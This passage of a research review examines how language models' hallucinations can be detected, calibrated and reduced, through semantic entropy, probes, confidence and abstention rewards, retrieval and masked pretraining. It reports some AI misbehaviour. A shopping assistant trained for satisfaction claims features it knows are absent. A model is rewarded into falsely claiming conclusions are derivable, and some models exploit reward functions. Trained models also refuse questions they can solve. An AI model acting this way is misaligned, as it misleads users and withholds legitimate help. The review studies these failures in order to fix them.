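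| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A predictor trained on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks. It might also have learned which questions are hard for everyone rather than which ones this particular model can answer. To check, the researchers compared two similarly capable models pretrained on different text. Each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's.

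### Semantic entropy

Repeated answers can differ in wording even when they agree in meaning, so a program that looks for signs of guessing has to compare meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a method with three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Another language model checks whether one answer implies a second and the second implies the first. If both hold, the two answers go in the same group.
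3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c).$$

If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose a model answers two questions about the invented botanist Ilse Vannerholt 20 times each, wording every answer differently. All 20 answers to the first question give Tartu as her birthplace. The answers to the second split almost evenly among the four reasons given earlier for the end of her career. The entropy over wordings is 4.3 bits for both questions, but the entropy over meanings is 0 bits for the first and about 2 bits for the second.

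The researchers tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. It had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy and 0.70 for P(True). A classifier trained on the models' internal activity also reached 0.69 and did worse on kinds of question absent from its training data. Semantic entropy doesn't have this weakness because it needs no training on marked answers.

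Grouping a model's repeated answers to a question can show when it is guessing. One model was correctly flagged when it gave different answers about what the protein STARD10 does, including cell movement, cell division and fat metabolism. But the method also wrongly flagged a model that gave the launch of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, because the grouping step treated these as different answers.

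For longer text, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Measuring the entropy of these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

The method can't catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time, because answers that all mean the same thing have zero semantic entropy. The researchers still counted such errors against the method, so the AUROC of 0.79 probably understates how well the method detects errors that change from one answer to the next.

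### Why agreement tracks accuracy

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that agreement between a base model's answers closely matches their accuracy. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that among questions with 70% confidence, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

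In more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest ones.

The explanation resembles the earlier argument for why pretraining keeps a base model's output close to its training text. Suppose that, on each question in some set, a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but those answers are right for only 60% of the questions. Making the most common answer less likely across the set would reduce the pretraining loss, so training should make that change if it is easy to learn.

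To calibrate its confidence in its answers, the network has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, so it needs some internal estimate of how its answers will be distributed before it writes any of them. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict that distribution from the question alone. On school mathematics problems, calibration was better for the models and answer styles whose distributions the add-on predicted well.

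Their theory covers only training that uses the pretraining type of loss, and calibration often failed after other kinds of training. A Mistral model stayed fairly well calibrated after fine-tuning on example responses but became much worse after training on preferences. The damage may be partly reversible, since Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human feedback by setting its temperature to 2.5. This suggests that the training had exaggerated the model's confidence without erasing the underlying information.

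Written reasoning also disrupted calibration in mathematics. A base model might reach the right answer in 30 of 50 attempts and give many different wrong answers in the rest. Its confidence, measured by agreement between attempts, would then be 60%, although the most common answer to such problems is almost always right. This is consistent with the evidence that reasoning improves models' stated confidence. A model states its confidence after working through the problem, while agreement between attempts depends on how often its reasoning goes wrong.

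### Reading correctness from internal activity

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used answers marked right or wrong to train linear probes to detect correctness from the internal activity of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Earlier work had usually read this activity at the last token of the answer or prompt. Orgad, Toker and colleagues also read it at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

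The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of both models.

| Signal | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, mathematics | Llama, trivia | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

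For Mistral, moving the probe to a different token raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.71 to 0.85. A low score for one method therefore doesn't mean the network lacks the information.

The signal was already strong just after the question, faded as the model wrote, and peaked at the answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) proposes that the signal comes from two sources, the question and the answer. The study tested 12 models by blocking the flow of information from the key words of the question and checking whether a probe's prediction changed. In one of the two types of case the paper describes, the prediction depended on information in the answer.

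Orgad and colleagues then used the probes to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. Since every candidate answered the same question, the probe couldn't succeed merely by recognizing easy questions. Accuracy rose on all three tasks tested. For some types of question, including those where the model was usually wrong but sometimes right, the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points. (The paper also reports a large gain for questions it labels as never producing the right answer. Choosing among samples couldn't help there, so the label is probably a misprint.)

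This is good evidence that the network holds information about correctness that its most probable answer doesn't reflect. But probes trained to identify types of error were worse at recognizing trivia questions that kept drawing the same wrong answer (AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67) than those that drew many different answers (0.84 to 0.90).

### What such a signal might really track

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones detects something that correlates with correctness in its test set. That could be a statement's truth or how often people have written it, and the two usually coincide in trivia. Researchers could separate them by testing a probe on popular misconceptions and on true facts that few people have written about. A probe that accepted the misconceptions would be tracking popularity.

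Self-grading has a similar limit. Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as a judgement about what people accept as true. If the only entry on Vannerholt gave the wrong birthplace, a model could recall the entry perfectly, give the same answer every time and rate it as true, and no measurement of the model alone would reveal the error.

A readable signal also doesn't have to influence what the model writes. In the experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names described earlier, some of the information that classifiers could read from a model had little effect on whether the model declined to answer. Orgad and colleagues used their probes to pick answers after the model had written them, so they didn't test whether the model uses the signal. Researchers could test that by altering the signal within its normal range and checking whether the model hedges, abstains or changes its answer.

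### The cost of weak discrimination

Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that good calibration can hide a serious practical problem. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 45% | 20 | 9 | 11 |

The calibration is perfect because each confidence figure equals the share of right answers at that level. There are 1,875 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,131 of them and equal confidence in 513, which gives an AUROC of 0.74.

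If the model gives only its 50 high-confidence answers, the share of wrong answers drops from 25% to 10%. But it withholds 30 of its 75 right answers, or 40%. Yona and colleagues call this loss a "utility tax".

They also simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with nearly perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it lost about 28% of them, and the loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

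The 5% in this simulation is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. By that measure, the errors in the 100-question example also fall to 5%. A user might instead want 95% of the answers they receive to be right. On the simulated curves, meeting that target would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers. This figure depends on the extreme end of two invented curves, so it is only a rough indication that the two targets are very different.

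AUROC also doesn't determine how many right answers are lost in avoiding a given share of errors. If the model sorted its answers into just two groups, with 80% of the errors in the lower one, an AUROC of 0.71 would mean losing 38% of the right answers instead of 52%. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of right answers lost against errors avoided.

Their range of 0.70 to 0.85 comes from published tests on factual questions. It includes the 0.79 for semantic entropy and a best score of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Orgad and colleagues' probes scored above the range in mathematics but within it on trivia, at 0.83 and 0.85.

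### Is the information missing or hard to extract?

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their truths from their errors, and point out that probes often fail on new subjects. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance but rarely beat a simple, probe-free measure based on token scores. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

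If a network marked every true statement in the same way, a probe trained on trivia should also work on mathematics. The failures to transfer are therefore evidence against a single truth signal, at least one that a linear probe can find. The network may still have information about each subject, because probes trained on a particular subject often work well on it. But training a probe for every subject is impractical, because users ask about everything and nobody has answers labelled right or wrong for every subject.

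Confident errors are a second piece of evidence. Simhi and colleagues found that a model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it answers the same question correctly in another context. Measures based on probability or agreement will tend to miss such errors, but a probe might catch some of them, since the model has stored the right answer.

The third piece of evidence comes from *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025). According to Yona and colleagues, the paper showed that developers can train models to admit intentional safety violations, but that this ability didn't carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn to report errors it doesn't represent internally.

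That reading is plausible, because a model that breaks a rule has both the rule and its own actions in its context, while a false birthday may look no different to it from a true one. But "cannot internally represent" is too strong for hallucinations in general, since semantic entropy and probes detect many of them. The training may have failed to connect the confession to a signal that exists. One could test this by checking whether a probe detects the hallucinations that the trained model fails to confess.

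Yona and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view, that models encode truth and researchers need better probes. The improvement from reading a different token supports this view. But they doubt the improvement will extend to the huge number of rarely mentioned facts, which a model has had little text to learn from.

### A test against late-2026 models

Yona and colleagues plotted the scores of leading models on a 2025 set of factual questions and found that none combined high accuracy with few errors. Most models answered nearly every question and made many errors, while the cautious ones gave fewer right answers.

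Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes closer to that combination. On the AA-Omniscience test described earlier, it gets between 45% and about 66% of the questions right and gives false answers to at most 2.3%, so at least 95% of its definite answers are right. A model that was poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones could reach that figure only by withholding many right answers, and the published scores don't show how many Carbon withheld.

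The table shows what two assumptions would imply. For the AUROC, an answer counts as high confidence, and anything else, including a partial answer, counts as low confidence.

| If Carbon had to answer every question | Right answers it now withholds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| It would get 79% right, as Claude Fable 5.2 does | 16%–43% | 0.73–0.88 |
| It would get 5 more right in every 100 than now | 7%–10% | 0.93–0.94 |

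In the first case, Carbon would fit the conjecture fairly well. In the second, it would tell its correct answers from its errors much better than the methods Yona and colleagues reviewed, and the trade-off would be much milder than they suggest. Google or an outside tester could find out which is true by making Carbon answer the questions it had declined and counting how many it gets right.

There is still a trade-off between models, since Fable 5.2 gets more questions right than Carbon but also gives more false answers. Carbon still makes some errors, so it doesn't refute the claim that a model can't perfectly separate its truths from its errors.

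### Are models indifferent to truth?

Some philosophers reject the idea that a model has truths and errors of its own to tell apart. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that a language model's false statements are bullshit rather than lies or hallucinations. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They think a language model can't be concerned with truth, and that its designers built it to produce text that merely looks like a statement of fact.

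Frankfurt's definition of bullshit includes a form of deception. In a passage quoted by the linguistics blog Language Log, he writes that bullshitters may not mean to deceive us about the facts but always try to deceive us about what they are doing. Routledge (2025) argues in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* that chatbots have no such motive, and that the concept loses its moral force without one. An actor rehearsing lines also doesn't care whether they are true, but isn't bullshitting.

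Hicks and colleagues partly answer this point about motives by distinguishing "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker hides their aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. Routledge's point counts mainly against the hard kind.

Routledge's second reply is that a system indifferent to truth can still be a guide to it. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, but it helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. The evidence on calibration supports this reply, because if a base model's output had no connection with truth, agreement between its answers would not indicate their accuracy.

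But Hicks and colleagues could accept everything about calibration and still maintain that models have no concern for truth, just as a compass points north without caring about north. The two sides mean different things by "indifferent". The measurements show that a model's output is connected with truth, but they can't show that the model cares about truth, and Routledge doesn't claim that it does.

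*The Polite Liar* (2025) defends the charge differently, by placing the indifference to truth in the reward rather than in any intention. On this account, a system is bullshitting if its reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are true. The charge then depends on how developers train a model, and would apply less to one rewarded for answers that someone has checked.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference. They estimate a model's "belief" $p$ in a statement from the probability it gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question. They then record whether it claims that the statement is true ($y=1$) or false ($y=0$), and calculate

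$$\text{BI} = 1-|r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim over many statements. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are unrelated. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception has a low index. So does a consistent liar, but its correlation is negative.

In one experiment, a shopping assistant based on Llama 3 8B had information about the cheapest product. The table shows how often it said the product had the feature the user wanted, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

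| Assistant's information about the feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training changed the model's claims much more than its answers to the multiple-choice questions. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

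This fits the argument of *The Polite Liar*, though it comes from small models and a reward that favoured pleasing the user. It also depends on calling a token probability a belief. The "belief" and the claim are both outputs of the same model, prompted in two different ways, and neither is clearly what the model really holds true. Still, when a model states that a feature is present, contrary to information it has and can report in another format, the error doesn't come from a lack of information, so better discrimination wouldn't fix it.

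## What reduces confident errors, and what does that show about their causes?

Changing the rewards used in training can cut a model's wrong answers by more than half, and giving a model documents to read lets it answer more questions correctly. The effect of rewards is evidence that models guess partly because training rewarded guessing. But a model that learns to abstain also withholds some answers it would have got right, so rewards aren't the only cause.

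Errors can become rarer for several reasons. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it learns the answers to ten of the questions it missed, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong but is no better at noticing what it doesn't know. If it instead declines 25 questions at random, it gets 45 right and 30 wrong, so it has only become more cautious. If it declines 25 questions and would have got 20 of them wrong, it gets 55 right and 20 wrong, which takes some knowledge of its own limits. Yona and colleagues warn that many reported reductions in hallucination come only from making a model more cautious. They recommend comparing how many right answers each method keeps at the same error rate.

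### Rewards for an accurate confidence figure

A right-or-wrong reward gives a lucky guess the same mark as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence figure $q$ with each answer and scored both. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier penalty, which weather forecasters have long used. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.09 at 30%, while a right answer scores 0.99 and 0.51 respectively.

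If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out at

$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals $p$. It then equals $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the correctness reward, a model that is 60% sure and says so would lose 0.24 on average from the Brier penalty, and could avoid the loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

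The type of penalty matters too. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.31 on average even if the model stated its confidence correctly, so a deliberately wrong answer would again score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit some combined rewards on practical datasets.

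Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two of the supplied paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had good reason to be more confident in some answers than in others. The table also gives averages for six question sets that they didn't use in training.

| Model | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: right | Calibration error | AUROC |
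|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the confidence reward, the model lost about one right answer in 100 on HotpotQA and none on the other datasets. It still answers every question, so it still gives wrong answers, but it now states lower confidence in many of them.

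Some of the information about which answers were right was available without the confidence reward. In the model trained only for right answers, token probabilities separated right from wrong HotpotQA answers with an AUROC of 0.72, while stated confidence did no better than chance. This supports the idea that the model has uncertainty that its output doesn't express. But on mathematics, token probabilities reached only 0.52, while a model trained with the confidence reward reached 0.67, so the training did more than put existing token probabilities into words.

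Prompting a model to analyse its uncertainty improved calibration much less than training it with a confidence reward. On HotpotQA, the model trained for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37, which the prompt reduced to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09, even without writing such an analysis.

The trained model's confidence figures are still imperfect. On unfamiliar subjects, it sometimes gives high confidence to several answers that can't all be true. For example, it might give 70% confidence that the invented botanist Ilse Vannerholt stopped work because of illness and 60% that she stopped because of marriage. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that, even after this kind of training, stated confidence clusters on a few values that right and wrong answers share. The paper attributes this to writing confidence as text and argues that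 a better reward can't fix it.

### Rewards for abstaining

A simpler method gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on one set of factual questions and tested it on four. For comparison, they trained another copy with a binary reward, which gave −1 for both errors and abstentions. The table shows averages over the four sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

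| Llama 3.1 8B | Documents | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | no | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | no | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Neutral reward for abstaining | no | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| No extra training | yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Binary reward | yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Neutral reward for abstaining | yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

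Without documents, the model that could abstain without penalty gave about one fewer right answer per 100 questions than the untrained model, and about 33 fewer wrong ones. The binary-reward model is a better baseline for counting the right answers lost by abstaining, because it shows how many questions a model with similar training gets right when it answers everything. Compared with that model, the abstaining model gave 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions without documents, and 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones with documents.

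These figures also give a rough measure of how well the model chose which questions to decline. Without documents, it gave 84% as many right answers as the binary-reward model and 32% as many wrong ones. If the two models would otherwise have given the same answers, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. The same calculation gives 0.73 with documents, and 0.73 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5 7B, the other model in the study. Yona and colleagues found a range of 0.70 to 0.85 for existing confidence measures, so the reward seems to have taught the models to act on a confidence signal of ordinary quality, without making it much more accurate.

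Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama with documents on the set of questions it had trained for.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more often when the reward for abstaining was higher, as the incentive account predicts. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 led to 7.5 fewer wrong answers and 1.1 fewer right ones per 100 questions. Raising it again to 0.5 removed only another 3.6 wrong answers, along with 6.1 right ones. The model could identify its most doubtful answers fairly well, and had been giving them because of the incentives. Its self-knowledge is more limited for the remaining errors, which look much more like its right answers, so avoiding them means withholding more right answers too.

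Example answers teach abstention less reliably than rewards do. In one comparison method, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right. Llama then declined to answer 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, most of which it solved without this training. The version trained with the neutral reward declined 3% of them and got 85% right.

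### When a model learns to refuse everything

Rewards can also make a model decline to answer too often. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and a model is right 70% of the time. Answering everything then scores −0.65 points per question on average ($0.7-0.3\times4.5$), while declining everything scores 0. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above 82%, but training may not produce that policy.

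Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can leave a model stuck abstaining. If a model answers with probability $a$, the reward's effect on its tendency to answer is proportional to $a(1-a)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should pull the model back towards answering, but that pull contains the same factor and so weakens too.

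In this analysis, the decision to answer depends partly on internal quantities that all questions share, so pressure against answering hard questions also suppresses answers to easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement. Within ten training steps of one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve.

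Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a simple rule for avoiding this. Let $p$ be a model's accuracy before training, $r$ the reward for a right answer and $b$ the reward for "I don't know". They predict that the model will keep answering if

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

Their 1.5-billion-parameter model got 70% of the school mathematics problems right, so if a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention should earn less than about 0.7. None of their runs above the threshold collapsed. The rule uses the model's average accuracy, even though an ideal model would decide whether to abstain on each question separately.

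Che and colleagues propose requiring the model to answer every question during training and report its confidence. Once the model is in use, a separate rule withholds low-confidence answers. In their experiments, this improved accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered.

A model that refuses problems it can solve has the answers, so its refusals are direct evidence of how strongly incentives affect its behaviour. Bottman and Oblomkov also found that incentives can have the reverse effect and produce false claims. They asked a model whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules, and rewarded it for claiming "derivable" without a proof. When this reward was larger than the one for correctly reporting that a conclusion didn't follow, the model learned to claim "derivable" on most problems where the conclusion didn't follow. A linear probe fitted before the training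 could still recover the true answer from the model's internal activity.

### Letting the user set the standard

A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow prompts that state how accurate its answers must be, the kind of instruction Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

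An earlier attempt had failed because of how GRPO, a common training method, scales rewards. It samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Suppose two responses abstain and two are wrong. At a target of 50%, wrong answers lose 1 point, so the rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1. At a target of 90%, they lose 9 points, so the rewards are 0, 0, −9 and −9. GRPO turns both sets into 1, 1, −1 and −1, which erases the difference between the targets. He and colleagues left out the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable.

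When the target rose from 10% to 90%, a model with 4 billion parameters increased its abstentions from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the target. Its right answers fell by about a quarter, from roughly 55 to 41 per 100 questions, while its wrong answers fell from roughly 26 to 10.

The gains were much larger in mathematics than on obscure facts. The table shows how far a 30-billion-parameter model's answers fell short of the requested accuracy, averaged over ten targets.

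| Questions | Reward for right answers only | Training with targets |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 22.1 points | 0 points |
| Questions with supplied paragraphs (HotpotQA) | 3.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA Verified) | 37.2 points | 36.8 points |

He and colleagues explain that errors on SimpleQA more often come from missing facts, so the training has less to work with. That explains why the model gave few right answers, but a model that could detect which facts it lacked could still abstain on those and meet the target on the few it had learned. The trained model scored better on a measure that gives credit for avoiding errors, so it probably abstained more, but it evidently couldn't pick out the facts it had learned. Poor self-assessment therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle for obscure facts than for mathematics, where a model can check its own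 working for signs of error.

### What the leading laboratories report

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, OpenAI lists reinforcement learning with human feedback, calculators and databases, document retrieval, and separate fact-checking systems as methods for reducing errors. Its training of GPT-5 on impossible tasks most resembles the abstention training described above.

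Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, recommends giving Claude explicit permission to say "I don't know" and states that this can "drastically reduce false information". If this permission has that effect, the model already had some basis for abstaining but answered by default. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Such cases would be rarer if the model knew more facts, but it would still present the remaining doubtful answers in the same way.

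### Documents and web search

Retrieval provides a model with text that may contain the answer, so it should help most when an error comes from a missing fact. In Wei and colleagues' results for Llama, retrieved documents raised the share of right answers under every kind of training tested. After abstention training, for example, the share of right answers rose from 31% to 44%, while the share of wrong answers barely changed.

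When given documents, the untrained Llama model abstained less, so it gave about 6 more right answers in 100 and 1 more wrong one. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, its right answers rose only from 10.5% to 12.5%, while its wrong answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0%. A page on the right subject may have made the model more likely to answer even without the necessary details. With documents, the untrained Qwen model improved on both measures, as its right answers rose from 23% to 39% and its wrong ones fell from 61% to 47%.

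Yona and colleagues argue that a search tool spares a model from having to store every fact, but that the model then has to control when it searches and how it uses the results. Looking up who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* wastes time, but if the model answers a question about Vannerholt's career without searching, it will probably invent something. If a web page gives her birth year as 1981 and the model has stored 1891, the model has to judge which date is more likely to be wrong. All these decisions depend on how well the model can assess its own knowledge.

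A low error rate with search turned on may therefore come from a good search engine, and the model's weakness will reappear when the search fails. Yona and colleagues propose lowering a model's score when it searches for facts it already knows or trusts sources that conflict with well-established knowledge, even if its final answer is right.

### Removing the stored facts

Facts a model has stored can also compete with the text it is given. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by stopping a model from learning most facts about named things. They replaced names in the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184, and each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document. They left dates and numbers in place, and the software that identified names missed 10% to 13% of them.

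They trained pairs of models with up to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the masked text. When someone asks the masked model a question, software replaces the names in the question and any documents, then puts the real names back into the answer. The table compares two models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Test | Original text | Masked text |
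|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (LAMA) | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD) | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Questions with retrieved passages (Natural Questions) | 35.7% | 44.9% |
| Abstentions on those questions | 11% | 19% |
| Unsupported answers with a search tool (Natural Questions) | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| AUROC of confidence, with context supplied | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The masked model had far fewer stored facts but gave fewer unsupported answers. Missing facts therefore don't have to lead to false statements, as long as the model relies on the evidence it is given. The result also supports the idea that familiar associations interfere with the use of supplied information. However, the model is nearly useless without documents, and nobody yet knows whether a much larger model would show the same benefit.

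Recall collapses partly because the test replaces names with placeholders, and nobody could answer "Where was PERSON1 born?" from memory. The placeholders may also help the model keep to the document, because it can use them to refer to names there but not to names it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues varied the masking at test time and report that the overall trends held.

The results with the search tool are harder to interpret. On another set of trivia questions, the masked model searched only 49% of the time but scored 61.7%. It had almost no stored facts, so it shouldn't have been able to answer many questions without searching. The score may leave out questions the model declined to answer. If it includes them, the model must have had some other source of answers.

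### Showing doubt and sources to the reader

Showing readers a model's uncertainty doesn't give the model new facts or change its incentives. If this helps readers judge answers, that is evidence that ordinary text leaves out useful information. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this does help, since readers judged answers better when the wording happened to match the model's confidence.

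Those experiments tested wording. Colouring each token by its probability would be a cruder signal, because it would also mark harmless word choices and could leave most of a false story unmarked. For example, it might mark only the word that begins Vannerholt's invented reason for leaving research. Marking whole claims, using confidence measured from repeated answers, would avoid both problems. It would take more computation, though, and would still not flag a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

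Yona and colleagues suggest marking only the doubtful part of a longer answer, such as one date or one line of code. They also want models to distinguish between reasons for doubt, since "It depends on what you meant" calls for a clearer question and "I do not recall" calls for a search. They were responding partly to the objection that people prefer decisive answers. The MetaFaith study provides some evidence against that objection, as its human judges usually preferred the more faithfully hedged responses.

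Labels that show where each claim came from can be wrong, whether they rely on the model's own account or on a probe, and even a correct label doesn't make the claim true. Anthropic's guide recommends direct quotations and citations, which a reader can check. These protect readers only if someone opens the source, which the lawyers who filed invented cases had not done.
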